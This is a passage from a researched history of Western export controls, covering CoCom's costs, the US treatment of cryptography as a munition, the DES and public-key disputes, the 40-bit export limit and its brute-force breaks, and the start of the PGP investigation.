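Finan compared the existing American system with one in which all CoCom members applied the same controls, so these figures mainly measure what American companies lost because their government was stricter than its allies. They do not measure the cost of CoCom as a whole. If every member had been equally strict, his method would have shown almost no loss of competitiveness, however much trade the embargo prevented.

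Finan called his lost-sales rate an order-of-magnitude estimate and thought the total was too low, partly because he had left out small companies that never tried to export. But he also inflated the total by counting some money twice, since profits and research budgets come out of sales. The Congressional Research Service (2000) points out that lost sales also usually exceed the true loss to the economy, which is the lost gains from trade. The estimates it reported for the controls of the following years were still very uncertain, ranging from $500 million to $14 billion.

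Where the costs fell is clearer. The 1987 panel found that 90% of licence applications were for exports to non-communist countries. Two thirds were for goods that any CoCom member could sell to China without asking the committee. American sellers were losing the most business over the products that mattered least to security, because buyers could often get them elsewhere.

In one case, an American company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument was not on the control list, but it contained processors and disk drives that several countries produced by the million. While American officials considered the application, a German competitor sold several similar instruments to the Eastern bloc.

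Of 170 companies that answered the panel's survey, 52% said they had lost sales in the past year mainly because of the controls, and 38% had customers who said they would prefer a non-American supplier. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that the panel saw this shift away from American suppliers as "already evident in Europe". Companies may well exaggerate the harm regulations do them, but smaller exporters had a particular reason to complain, since the government was two and a half times as likely to refuse their applications as those of large exporters.

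The American rules on reselling goods to third countries also caused friction with allies. No other CoCom member had such rules, and most allied governments saw them as infringing on their sovereignty and refused to help enforce them. About 90% of the applications to resell, by value, came from American companies and their foreign affiliates, which suggests that many independent foreign companies ignored the rules or had never heard of them.

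The 1982 pipeline dispute did more serious political damage. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and normally a close ally of Reagan, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister suggested that the American sanctions might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance, but the alliance survived. The sanctions went beyond anything CoCom had agreed, so it would be unfair to blame the embargo for the whole quarrel.

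### Why scholars disagree

Marks makes the strongest claim for CoCom, arguing that export controls played a critical role in winning the Cold War. He recalls that, to visitors after 1989, Russia looked more like America in the early 1950s than a modern Western country. But one would also expect poor consumer goods and old-fashioned towns in an economy that could not make good use of technology.

Galeev and Sastry differ from Lind and Mastanduno more in emphasis than in their accounts of what happened. Galeev and Sastry write of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but they also call its results mixed and describe weak enforcement, a great deal of smuggling and Soviet agencies that wasted what they obtained. Lind and Mastanduno stress CoCom's failures but accept that the controls plausibly helped the West to keep its lead.

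The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as success. Lind and Mastanduno judge CoCom by whether it kept key technologies from the Soviet Union and stopped the country from remaining a dangerous rival, and it did neither. Galeev and Sastry do not define success, but they pay more attention to how the competition in computing turned out. They note that the Soviet Union never developed computer companies that could compete abroad, and they think CoCom strengthened the head start that American companies had gained with the transistor. Lind and Mastanduno say the Soviet economy mattered more than the embargo, whereas Galeev and Sastry do not rank the two causes.

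Galeev and Sastry conclude from CoCom's history that multilateral institutions should be stronger and that controlled goods should be tracked better after they leave the factory. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal successor to CoCom because they expect it to force allies into choices that many would refuse to make.

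## Cryptography on the Munitions List and the attempt to restrict research, 1954 to 1991

CoCom's embargo depended on agreement among allies, but the United States also had its own, stricter rules for cryptography, which treated every cipher device as a munition. On 17 November 1954 the Federal Register (1954), the government's official journal of regulations, published a new Munitions List from the State Department. Category XI, for miscellaneous articles, included "Cryptographic devices (encoding and decoding)" along with helium gas and landing mats. The cipher entry was not limited to devices "specially designed for military use", as the entry for electronic navigation aids was, and it did not distinguish strong devices from weak ones.

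Cipher devices may have joined the list a little earlier. The list that President Truman (1948) proclaimed did not name them, though its final entry covered any classified material used in warfare. Another list followed in 1953. The Allied Control Council (1946), which governed occupied Germany, had already put cipher machines on a list of restricted war materials, but it exempted most items in the same group if they had a normal peacetime use and were not specially designed for military use.

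Under the 1954 rules, an exporter needed a State Department licence, normally valid for six months. The Secretary of State would refuse any export that was contrary to American security or foreign policy. Anyone who wilfully broke the rules risked a $25,000 fine, two years in prison, or both.

Category XIII also covered technical data about the listed articles. The rules exempted published material, as the 1992 version also did, but they counted "any release of technical data for foreign use" as an export. A journal article was therefore exempt once published, but it was unclear whether its author needed a licence to publish it. For two decades this uncertainty hardly mattered, because few people outside government wrote about ciphers.

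### A market of governments

Few people outside government bought cipher machines. In February 1955 the NSA sent its leading cryptologist, William Friedman, to Switzerland to see Boris Hagelin, whose company Crypto AG sold cipher machines around the world. *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)* (Friedman, 1955) lists the customers by country, and nearly all the buyers it names were foreign ministries or armed forces. The Belgian forces had ordered more than 200 machines and the French foreign ministry about 100. Jordan had bought about 30, which Britain was paying for. Hagelin's factory could make only 60 to 80 machines of its main line a month.

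Treating ciphers as munitions burdened American business very little in the 1950s because cryptography was then, according to Diffie and Landau, an almost entirely military technology. They compare the simple voice scramblers that civilians used to glowing watch dials beside atomic bombs.

American licensing could not control sales by Crypto AG, a Swiss company, so the NSA dealt privately with its owner, Hagelin. Friedman brought him a secret proposal, and he accepted at once. According to the National Security Archive (2020), a research group that publishes declassified documents, their agreement was probably the first to limit the strength of the equipment Crypto AG sold to certain customers. Hagelin was already offering Egypt and India only his C-52 machine, not the more secure CX-52. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company. An arrangement like this could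 work while a few firms supplied most of the governments that did not build their own machines.

### The Data Encryption Standard

By the late 1960s banks were sending large payments by wire and connecting cash machines to central computers. A bank clerk could check a telephone instruction by recognising the caller's voice or ringing back, but computers exchanging instructions automatically had no such checks and needed cryptography. Federal agencies also held growing files of tax, health and personnel records that were sensitive but not classified.

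In 1973 the U.S. National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher that everyone could use. IBM submitted one developed from work by its researcher Horst Feistel. The bureau published the design in 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Federal agencies had to use it whenever the law required them to protect unclassified information.

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time. It splits them into two halves and mixes one half with part of the key, then uses the result to alter the other half. It does this 16 times, swapping the halves between rounds. In each round, eight small tables called S-boxes replace groups of six bits with groups of four. Without the S-boxes, an eavesdropper could write the cipher as a set of simple equations and solve them for the key.

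The key has 56 bits, and critics thought this too short. Whitfield Diffie, later Landau's co-author, and Martin Hellman of Stanford University calculated in 1977 what an attacker would have to spend. They imagined a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second. There are 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 72,000 trillion, so the full search would take

2⁵⁶ / 10¹² ≈ 72,000 seconds,

which is 20 hours, and an average search would take ten. They put the cost of the machine at $20 million. Spread over five years of continuous use, that came to about $5,000 for each key found. An intelligence agency could easily afford this, and Diffie and Hellman expected the price to fall steeply as chips improved. They wanted a key of at least 128 bits.

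The bureau's experts replied that such a machine would cost several times as much and was unlikely to exist before about 1990. Nobody had built one, so both sides were relying on estimates. The critics were right about the trend, although the first publicly known machine to find a DES key by brute force did not appear until 1998.

The dispute was bitter because the NSA had advised on the design. IBM's engineers insisted that the cipher was their own work. In 1978 a Senate committee found that the NSA had not tampered with it but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. According to the NSA's later account, it had asked for 48 bits when IBM's design had 64, and the two settled on 56. A 48-bit key would have been 256 times easier to find than a 56-bit key.

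IBM and the NSA also refused to explain how they had chosen the S-boxes, so some critics suspected a hidden weakness that only the NSA could exploit. The suspicion was wrong. In 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new method of attacking ciphers, and DES resisted it unusually well. IBM later disclosed that its designers had known of the method in 1974, had built the S-boxes to withstand it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. The agency had therefore helped to protect DES against this method while keeping the key short enough for a well-funded attacker to find by trying every possibility.

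### A method that fits in a journal article

In November 1976 Diffie and Hellman published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Ralph Merkle, then a student, had independently worked on the same problem. In a small example of the Diffie-Hellman method, Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5, and each picks a secret number.

1. Alice picks 3. She works out 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 10.
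2. Bob picks 4. He works out 5⁴ = 625, divides by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 4.
3. Alice raises Bob's 4 to the power of 3 and gets 64, which leaves 18. Bob raises Alice's 10 to the power of 4 and gets 10,000, which also leaves 18.

They now share the number 18, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 10 and 4, and must work backwards to one of the secret numbers. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knew a practical way to do it with numbers hundreds of digits long.

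In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a public-key cipher. *Scientific American* described it that August, and the inventors offered their full report to any reader who sent a stamped envelope. Thousands of readers in many countries sent one.

Hellman recalled that colleagues outside the government were ecstatic and that the NSA was "apoplectic". The agency accepted that he and Diffie had used no classified information but regarded their technique as classified anyway. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found the main public-key methods by 1974 and kept them secret. Academics found the same methods independently, so the secrecy delayed public knowledge by only two or three years.

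### The letter to the engineers' society

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published much of the new research on cryptography. He warned that its journals and conferences might violate the arms regulations, since foreigners could read the papers and attend the talks. He singled out a symposium planned for October at Cornell University. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member of the society, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied asking him to write, and the Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own.

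The IEEE told its authors that they and their employers were responsible for getting any clearance they needed. MIT delayed the RSA reports for some months while it took legal advice, then mailed them. Stanford's lawyer thought that publication was lawful but was less sure that the university could defend students if the government prosecuted them. Hellman therefore presented his students' papers for them at Cornell, and the government prosecuted nobody.

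In May 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised the White House that it would be unconstitutional to require scientists to get a licence before sharing ideas about cryptography. Such a requirement is a prior restraint, meaning that it lets officials stop speech before anyone hears it, and American courts rarely allow this. The opinion was not widely known until 1980, so for two years researchers faced a licensing rule that the government's own lawyers doubted. In 1980 the State Department announced that it would apply the rule only to information with a direct use in making or operating controlled products, and not to general research.

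### Secrecy orders and research grants

The government had stronger legal authority over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office could forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if a defence agency thought disclosure would harm national security. An inventor who ignored the order risked two years in prison. These orders could apply to people who had never worked for the government or received money from it.

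In April 1978 the Patent Office sent secrecy orders to two applicants. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device with a federal research grant. His chancellor protested publicly that the order violated academic freedom, and the office withdrew it in June. The other applicant, Carl Nicolai, had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios with three friends in Seattle.

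Nicolai's group had no university to support it. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the inventors needed a permit even to discuss the patent with a man who was helping them. The Patent Office told them that the Army was responsible for the order. Government files later showed that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was responsible. The inventors took their story to the journal *Science*, which reported it in September, and the Patent Office lifted the order in October.

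Secrecy orders worked badly even when nobody protested. In the early 1950s, American officials kept one on one of Hagelin's patent applications, although he had filed openly in ten other countries. One official recommended lifting the order because there was no longer any secret to protect.

The NSA also tried to influence research grants. In the mid-1970s its officials told the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the university work, that only the NSA had authority to fund cryptography. The foundation found no law to support this, but agreed to let the agency comment on the technical merit of proposals. In 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his next project because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would control what he could publish. After the press covered the dispute, the foundation provided the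 money itself.

### Voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in July 1977, argued the agency's case in public. In a 1979 speech he warned that unrestrained discussion of cryptology posed a "very real and critical danger" to signals intelligence. Foreign governments might find better ciphers in the journals and stop using ones that the NSA could read. Papers on codebreaking might also reveal weaknesses in American ciphers, or lead other countries to check their own. The agency could hardly prove any of this, because naming a cipher it had broken would prompt the owner to change it.

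The researchers replied that banks, companies and private citizens also needed protection, and that letting many people attack a cipher was the way to find out whether it was sound. In the quarrel over DES, they had distrusted a design whose reasons were secret. They argued that foreign mathematicians could make the same discoveries, so restrictions would mainly hold back Americans. They also objected to a censor whose decisions they could not examine.

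At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group in 1980. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. Diffie and Landau report that the government had wanted powers like those it claimed over atomic energy, where some information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and that the NSA hoped the group would recommend legal restraints. The group's report of February 1981 proposed only a voluntary trial. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication, the agency would say whether it wanted changes, and an author who disagreed could go to an advisory committee. Authors could still publish regardless of the advice they received. Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint would damage research and that the NSA had not shown a need for it.

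Some authors submitted papers to the NSA for voluntary review, and the agency seldom asked for changes. Meanwhile the field grew quickly, with annual conferences in California from 1981 and in Europe from 1982. The review let the agency see some research early, but there is little sign that it kept important results from foreign readers.

The arrangement failed publicly in 1989. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had designed two fast ciphers called Khufu and Khafre. Xerox sent his paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers. One of them gave the paper to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on an internet discussion group, where readers around the world could copy it.

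Secrecy orders also continued to embarrass the government. In 1987 the Patent Office, acting for the Army, imposed one on a method by Shamir and two colleagues for proving identity without revealing a password. All three were Israelis working in Israel, and they had already lectured on the method abroad. The office soon withdrew the order, reportedly with the NSA's help.

Inman later thought he had worried about the wrong thing. In *An Early History of the Crypto Wars*, a post for the security company F-Secure, Sean (2015) quotes him as saying he would rather have asked "how quickly they were going to be able to make [cryptosystems] available".

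### From papers to products

Diffie and Landau argue that the government soon saw that it could control the deployment of cryptography even if it could not control research. A published cipher protects people only once a manufacturer builds it into something they use. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to produce two versions of its products. The export rules therefore also affected what Americans could buy, and let the NSA slow the spread of strong encryption at home without a law against it.

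In the mid-1980s the NSA also tried to replace DES. It offered American manufacturers its own new ciphers, sealed inside tamper-resistant modules so that users could not study them, and announced that it would stop endorsing DES for new equipment. Banks objected because they had spent heavily on DES and needed systems that their foreign branches could use, and the National Bureau of Standards renewed the standard in 1988. By then Congress had passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the bureau, rather than the NSA, responsible for protecting unclassified federal computers.

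The State Department kept control of cryptographic exports but relaxed it in stages. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) lists these stages, using information from the NSA. Until 1983, every export of a cryptographic product needed an individual licence. That year the department introduced distribution licences, a type already available to exporters of civilian goods.

The next change concerned products that detect changes to a message but do not hide its contents. A bank can run a payment order through DES with a secret key and attach the last few digits of the result as a code. The receiving bank repeats the calculation, and if someone has changed the amount, the codes will not match. The order stays readable, so an intelligence agency can still read it. In 1987 the government began transferring control over exports of such products to the Commerce Department. It decided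 case by case because a chip that computes these codes can often encrypt messages as well. From 1990 Commerce controlled the whole category.

Also in 1990, the State Department began to release some mass-market software that did keep messages secret. It still judged each product separately, with the NSA's advice, and had not yet published a key length that software companies could rely on when designing programs.

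## The 40-bit limit and export-grade software, 1992 to 1996

Software companies wanted a rule they could design for, and by 1992 Representative Mel Levine of California had introduced a bill to allow the export of any encryption program already on general sale. The NSA preferred a compromise and negotiated with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. A mailing-list message of 23 June, *Re: PEM and the NSA/SPA draft agreement* (1992), reported that the talks had fallen through around the time they became public. But on 17 July the association and the Bush administration reached an agreement, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992).

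The agreement promised quick approval for mass-market programs that used either of two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with keys of no more than 40 bits. Both ciphers belonged to RSA Data Security, a Californian company that kept their designs secret and licensed them to other firms. Diffie and Landau therefore describe the agreement as a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security. The State Department passed qualifying programs to Commerce through commodity jurisdiction, and their makers could then sell them abroad much like other software. Industry representatives could meet the NSA twice a year to ask for looser limits. Encryption that companies weakened for export became known as export-grade.

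The State Department had long licensed cryptography exports and had been releasing some mass-market programs case by case since 1990, so Reason overstated the restrictions when it wrote that the NSA had effectively prohibited all such exports before the agreement. The agreement mattered because companies could now know whether they could export a program before they wrote it.

The National Research Council found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA would approve only what it could easily break. The council pointed out that, by this reasoning, approval would prove a cipher too weak, so the government and the industry could never agree on a key length.

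### The technical conditions

The State Department published the conditions in October 1992 in its newsletter, *Defense Trade News*. They did not appear in the Federal Register, so the department could change them without inviting public comment. A program qualified automatically if it met these requirements:

- It encrypted data with RC2 or RC4 and a 40-bit key.
- If it contained both ciphers, it never applied both to the same data.
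- It exchanged keys using a public-key method with numbers of at most 512 bits, a symmetric cipher with keys of at most 64 bits, or both.
- Neither the user nor another program could alter the encryption, the handling of keys or the key lengths.

The second condition closed a loophole, since encrypting a message twice with different keys makes a brute-force search harder. The last condition stopped customers from buying the weak program and switching it to a longer key.

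The 512-bit limit gave eavesdroppers another way to read messages. A program that used a public-key method would typically encrypt each new 40-bit key with the recipient's public key and send it. Anyone who worked out the matching private key could then read every message key sent to that recipient. Finding the private key was harder than a single 40-bit search. In 1994 volunteers had factored a 129-digit number, which took about 50 times as much computing as the first 40-bit key search described below, and a 512-bit number has about 155 digits. But an eavesdropper had to do the work only once for each public key.

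A company also had to show that its program used the approved cipher correctly. The State Department sent the company test data, called a vector, and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its program and returned the result, which the department compared with the correct answer. A program that used a different cipher, or a modified version of RC4, would produce a different result. The department could not learn from the test what other functions the program contained, so it still depended on the company's description.

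When the Commerce Department took over most encryption exports at the end of 1996, it put nearly the same conditions into its regulations. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set a limit of seven working days for decisions on 40-bit RC2 and RC4 programs, and 15 for other mass-market encryption software. Mass-market programs were those that shops sold from stock, over the counter, by post or by telephone, and that customers could install without much help. Approval normally covered only the object code. A company that also wanted to export its source code had to remove the encryption from it, or supply that part as object code with the connections to it hidden.

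### How long a 40-bit key lasted

Critics called the limit too low as soon as the association announced it. In *NSA allows encryption*, Garfinkel quoted Dave Banisar of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, who said such weak keys would "promulgate a false sense of security". Jim Bidzos, the president of RSA Data Security, estimated that a computer carrying out 100 million instructions a second would need a year to break a message. He thought the main danger came from engineers who used their employers' computers at night. An executive at the computer maker NeXT estimated that a few hundred of its workstations could break a message in a day.

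In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer, challenged people to decrypt a recording of an encrypted order placed with the online shop of Netscape, whose Navigator was then the leading web browser. The order contained a made-up name and address. Netscape's encryption system, SSL, used RC4 with a 128-bit key, but the export version sent 88 of those bits in the clear and kept only 40 secret. The 88 visible bits changed with each session, so an eavesdropper could not prepare a table of answers in advance and had to run a new search for each session.

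Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, announced the answer on 15 August. He had divided the possible keys among about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at INRIA and two other institutions in Paris. The machines tried keys until they found one that correctly decrypted a part of the exchange whose contents he already knew. The search took eight days at an average of 850,000 keys a second, and it ended after a little more than half the keys had been tried.

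Another group had found the same key about two hours earlier. Its main computer, a parallel machine called a MasPar, averaged 1.5 million keys a second, faster than all of Doligez's machines together. But the group had searched the upper half of the range first, and the key was near the top of the lower half, so it had to try more than 99.6% of the keys, according to Richard Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist. Later in August, volunteers working together over the internet solved a second challenge from Finney in under 32 hours.

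The other widely reported break used much less equipment. Andrew Twyman, the MIT student, ran his search on a single $83,000 graphics computer made by Integrated Computing Engines. The company's press release is dated 10 January 1996, and Golombek (1996) forwarded it to a mailing list in *Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days*. A trade paper had already reported the result on 25 December.

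| | Doligez | Twyman |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 1995 | December 1995 to January 1996 |
| Equipment | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | One graphics computer attached to a PC |
| Average speed (keys a second) | 850,000 | 830,000 |
| Time taken | 8 days | Just under 8 days |
| Estimated computing cost | $10,000 (Netscape) | $584 (the computer's maker) |

At Twyman's speed, trying every 40-bit key would have taken about 15 days. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so trying every key would take 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as long. At $584 for each 40-bit key, breaking one 56-bit key on the same kind of machine would have cost about $38 million. Purpose-built chips would have been far cheaper, as Diffie and Hellman had argued in 1977.

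The $584 figure should be treated with some caution. The company divided the computer's price by the number of days in three years and multiplied the result by 7.7, the average number of days a search would take. This assumes the machine would be kept busy for all three years, and it leaves out electricity and programming. The company was also advertising its own product. It had used Finney's first challenge, as the Netscape engineer Weinstein (1995) confirmed in *Re: Netscape 40-bit cracking*, so Twyman was solving a puzzle whose answer had been public for months. The demonstration was still useful evidence of how little equipment a search required.

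The breaks also help check the earlier estimates. Diffie and Landau write that a personal computer of 1992 could have broken a 40-bit message in about a month. At the average speed of Doligez's workstations in 1995, one machine would have needed about five years to try every key. Diffie and Landau's estimate therefore seems much too short, at least for RC4 as Netscape used it, and Bidzos's was closer. Bidzos was also right about where the computing power would come from, since Doligez used machines he had access to through his job.

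Netscape replied that a thief would have to spend another eight days and $10,000 on the next message, making this a poor way to steal credit card numbers. That was reasonable for a single card, but companies were starting to rely on the same system for larger businesses. Arthur reported in *Net's pounds 30bn secret is revealed* that Barclays Bank used it for an online shopping centre with eight major retailers. A rival's product plans or a file of medical records could also be worth far more than $10,000 and might need to stay secret for years.

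In September 1995 two researchers found a much faster attack on Navigator. The program chose its keys in a partly predictable way, so the researchers could recover one within a few hours on a single workstation. A longer key would not have fixed this programming error.

### Why the NSA did not like 40 bits either

Diffie and Landau explain why the 40-bit limit was not a complete victory for the NSA, even though a researcher could break 40-bit encryption with borrowed computers. An intelligence agency that intercepts communications in bulk has to decide within a fraction of a second whether each message is worth recording. It can do this with readable text, for example by looking for a name or a telephone number, but with an encrypted message it must first find the key.

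Suppose the agency had machines a thousand times as fast as Twyman's. One of them would find a 40-bit key in about 11 minutes on average, quick enough for a message analysts already know they want. But to open one new encrypted message every second, the agency would need more than 650 such machines. It would then have to throw away most of the messages because they would be of no interest.

Encryption could even help the agency while few people used it, because encrypted messages stood out and the agency could record them all for later. If everyone's software encrypted by default, the recordings would fill the agency's disks. Diffie and Landau think 40-bit encryption on even a few per cent of the world's communications would have been a formidable barrier to signals intelligence.

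Customers and the NSA were therefore concerned with different key strengths. A company with valuable secrets needed a key that could withstand one determined attacker, but even weaker keys could deprive the NSA of much of its bulk collection. The 40-bit limit left those secrets vulnerable and also made bulk collection harder, since it let American companies put some encryption into programs with millions of users. No intermediate key length would have satisfied both sides, because any key longer than 40 bits would have hindered the NSA still more.

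### Exemptions for banks and authentication

Some products could use stronger encryption. The Munitions List excluded equipment for "banking or money transactions", such as cash machines, shop payment terminals and links between banks, as long as customers could use it for nothing else. The exemptions, reprinted in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996), also covered pay television decoders, antivirus programs and the decryption of copy-protected software. The banking exemption set no maximum key length. According to the National Research Council, security officials accepted that the world's financial system deserved strong protection, and banks had been the main buyers of encryption when the government granted the exemption.

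Online shopping made that boundary harder to defend. An order to a web shop contains payment details as well as a name, an address and a list of purchases. In 1995 one company won permission to export strong encryption for internet commerce, but only for a small part of each transaction message.

The exemption for authentication covered products that checked passwords, confirmed a user's identity or detected changes to a message. Control over these products had moved fully to the Commerce Department in 1990. A product lost the exemption if it could also encrypt ordinary files or text.

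The State Department also had an unwritten practice of licensing stronger encryption, often 56-bit DES, in most cases for internal use by American-controlled companies abroad and for banks of any nationality. But exporters could not count on this. Officials told one American technology company that approval to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices would be a formality, but the company was still waiting more than a year later. Another multinational had a customer support office in China, where intruders apparently copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the usual practice did not clearly apply.

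Even an American taking a laptop with encryption software on a business trip needed a temporary export licence. In February 1994 the government promised to end this requirement, but the new rule took effect only in February 1996. Travellers could then take such software to most countries for their own use, if they kept it with them or locked it in a hotel room or safe, and kept a record of each trip for five years.

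### Programs with a socket for encryption

The 1992 conditions prevented customers from altering the encryption inside a program. A company could try to avoid this restriction by selling a program that had no encryption but had an interface for plugging in a separate encryption module. The council called this interface a socket. A foreign customer could then use it to add a strong module from another supplier.

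The State Department and the NSA also treated these programs as munitions, on the grounds that they had a latent ability to encrypt, although the arms regulations did not mention them. Companies generally understood the practice and did not challenge it, though they disliked relying on an unwritten rule. The practice continued after encryption export controls moved to the Commerce Department. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, explains that officials still counted a program with "a hole for crypto" as encryption software at the end of the decade.

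The practice conflicted with the normal way of writing large programs. Programmers divide the work into modules with clear connections between them, so that they can replace one module without rewriting the rest. One major company told the council that it hesitated to do this even when customers could not see the connections. It feared that officials would refuse approval because a skilled person could find a connection in the object code and replace the module behind it. The alternative was to spread the encryption throughout the program, which would have made the domestic and export versions almost separate products.

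The rule was also hard to apply consistently. Some programs had general-purpose interfaces that accepted modules for file compression or backups as well as encryption. Officials would have struggled to justify refusing a licence for every such program.

### Weaker products at home

American law did not limit the encryption that companies could sell in the United States, and buyers could get a strong standalone encryption program. But most people used whatever encryption came with their browser or operating system, and the export rules had a large effect on that software.

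Netscape made two versions of Navigator. Customers in the United States and Canada could buy a boxed version that offered 128-bit RC4, among other ciphers. The version on the internet used 40-bit keys, because people abroad could download it. Downloading was much more convenient, so the weak version was more common even among Americans.

Netscape could not easily have offered a strong version for Americans to download. The council found no formal document that explained whether posting encryption software on an American site counted as export, or whether the export happened only when a foreigner downloaded it. In a 1994 letter, the State Department apparently accepted either of two precautions. The site could admit only computers in the United States and Canada, or it could keep the program in a directory whose name changed every few minutes and give the current name in a public notice that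 restricted the software to those countries. But the letter advised one law firm about one set of facts and did not bind the department in other cases.

Microsoft chose a single version of Windows NT 4.0 for American and foreign customers and had received permission to ship it by early 1996. The operating system had a socket for encryption modules that the government had approved, and every copy came with a 40-bit RC4 module. Americans could replace this module with a stronger one, but the council expected many would not.

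The controls could weaken even products they were not supposed to affect, such as Kerberos, a system for proving a user's identity to the computers on a network. Its developers distributed the source code over the internet. Kerberos used DES to check identities and, as a secondary feature, could encrypt the data that users sent. To avoid breaking the export rules, most sites removed all the cryptographic code from the copies they offered, including the code that checked identities. A version that only checked identities might have qualified for the authentication exemption, but as far as the council knew, nobody had obtained a formal ruling on such a version in source code. One company had removed every cryptographic feature from a different product because it expected trouble with exports. Some of these losses therefore came from caution and poor information about the rules, though the rules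 were confusing enough to explain both.

### Why companies avoided making two versions

Writing a second version with a longer key cost relatively little, but the council found that the company then had to spend more on marketing, manufacturing, supporting and maintaining both versions. A database program might run on 50 kinds of computer, and a second version would double the number of combinations to support. The two versions also had to work together, so a customer with strong encryption would still have to use weak encryption with a foreign partner, and an attacker would target the foreign end of the connection.

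Diffie and Landau point out that selling two versions also showed foreign customers they were getting less than the company's best. According to the council, large corporate buyers regarded the strong American version as normal and the export version as defective. Companies made about half their sales abroad, so they had good reason not to draw attention to the difference.

A second key length could be seen as just another cost of exporting, like fitting different plugs, translating manuals or meeting local safety standards. The council took this argument seriously and agreed that companies would have made stronger domestic versions if enough Americans had been willing to pay for them. Most customers bought a word processor to write documents and gave little thought to its encryption.

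But unlike a plug standard, which a company can look up, the State Department's decisions on encryption stronger than 40 bits were unpredictable. The department did not have to explain a refusal, some of its reasons were secret, and no independent body heard appeals. The NSA would discuss a design in advance but would not promise to approve it. Officials said they decided most applications within a few weeks. Companies replied that this left out the much longer negotiations beforehand, in which the NSA sometimes told them not to apply. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

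Fast approval for 40-bit products therefore opened a foreign market and gave companies one predictable choice among several uncertain ones. Many companies then used 40-bit encryption in the products they sold everywhere. The FBI told the council in December 1995 that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products inside the United States.

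## How copied and foreign-written encryption software escaped the controls, 1991 to 1999

The 40-bit limit applied to companies that had to ask permission to export software. When the State Department published its conditions in October 1992, people abroad could already get much stronger encryption for free. Once someone had taken a single copy of an American program abroad, foreigners could make as many more as they liked. Foreign programmers could also write their own software from published descriptions of the ciphers, or add strong encryption to American programs exported with weak encryption or none. Source code could also leave the country as a printed book. Apart from the unlicensed copying, all of this was apparently legal.

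### The release of PGP

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email. In 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages. As Zimmermann explained in *Author's preface to the book* (1995), he feared that publishing such a program would soon be illegal, so he hurried to release PGP first. The resolution failed shortly afterwards.

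The *PGP User's Guide* (1991) for the first version is dated 5 June 1991. That day Zimmermann sent the program to two friends, as he recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001). Allan Hoeltje posted it on Peacenet, a network available to political activists worldwide. Kelly Goen uploaded it to electronic bulletin boards around the United States and to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". The label was only advisory and had little effect, though Zimmermann thought it controlled where the network sent the message.

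Once PGP was on computers abroad, officials could not seize it as they had seized Richard Mueller's VAXes. PGP also ran on ordinary personal computers, so foreign users avoided the trouble that Soviet programmers had with IBM's software.

Zimmermann had missed five mortgage payments while writing PGP and went back to paid work, expecting to leave the program alone for a while. But volunteers from many countries offered to improve it. In September 1992 they and Zimmermann released PGP 2.0, which had better ciphers, ran on several kinds of computer and came in about ten foreign languages. Later versions encrypted messages with IDEA, a cipher with 128-bit keys. By 1994 very little of Zimmermann's original code remained, so the program that American officials were trying to keep from being exported was partly the work of foreigners.

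### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

On 12 February 1993 a Customs investigator in San Jose, California, telephoned Zimmermann and asked to visit him the following week. She wanted to know how PGP had left the country. He told her he had not exported it but that software on American internet sites could leak overseas, according to his message of that day, *PGP Customs investigation* (1993).

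By September the case had reached a federal grand jury, which hears evidence in private and decides whether to charge someone with a crime. Zimmermann reported in *PGP Customs investigation subpoena* (1993) that ViaCrypt, a Phoenix company about to sell a commercial version of PGP, had received a grand jury order on 14 September to hand over all its records on the international distribution of PGP since 1 June 1991. The grand jury also sent an order to a second software publisher, according to Markoff's New York Times report, *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs* (1993). Customs told Zimmermann, who was the principal target, that the case had escalated because the State Department had recently ruled that PGP was not exportable.

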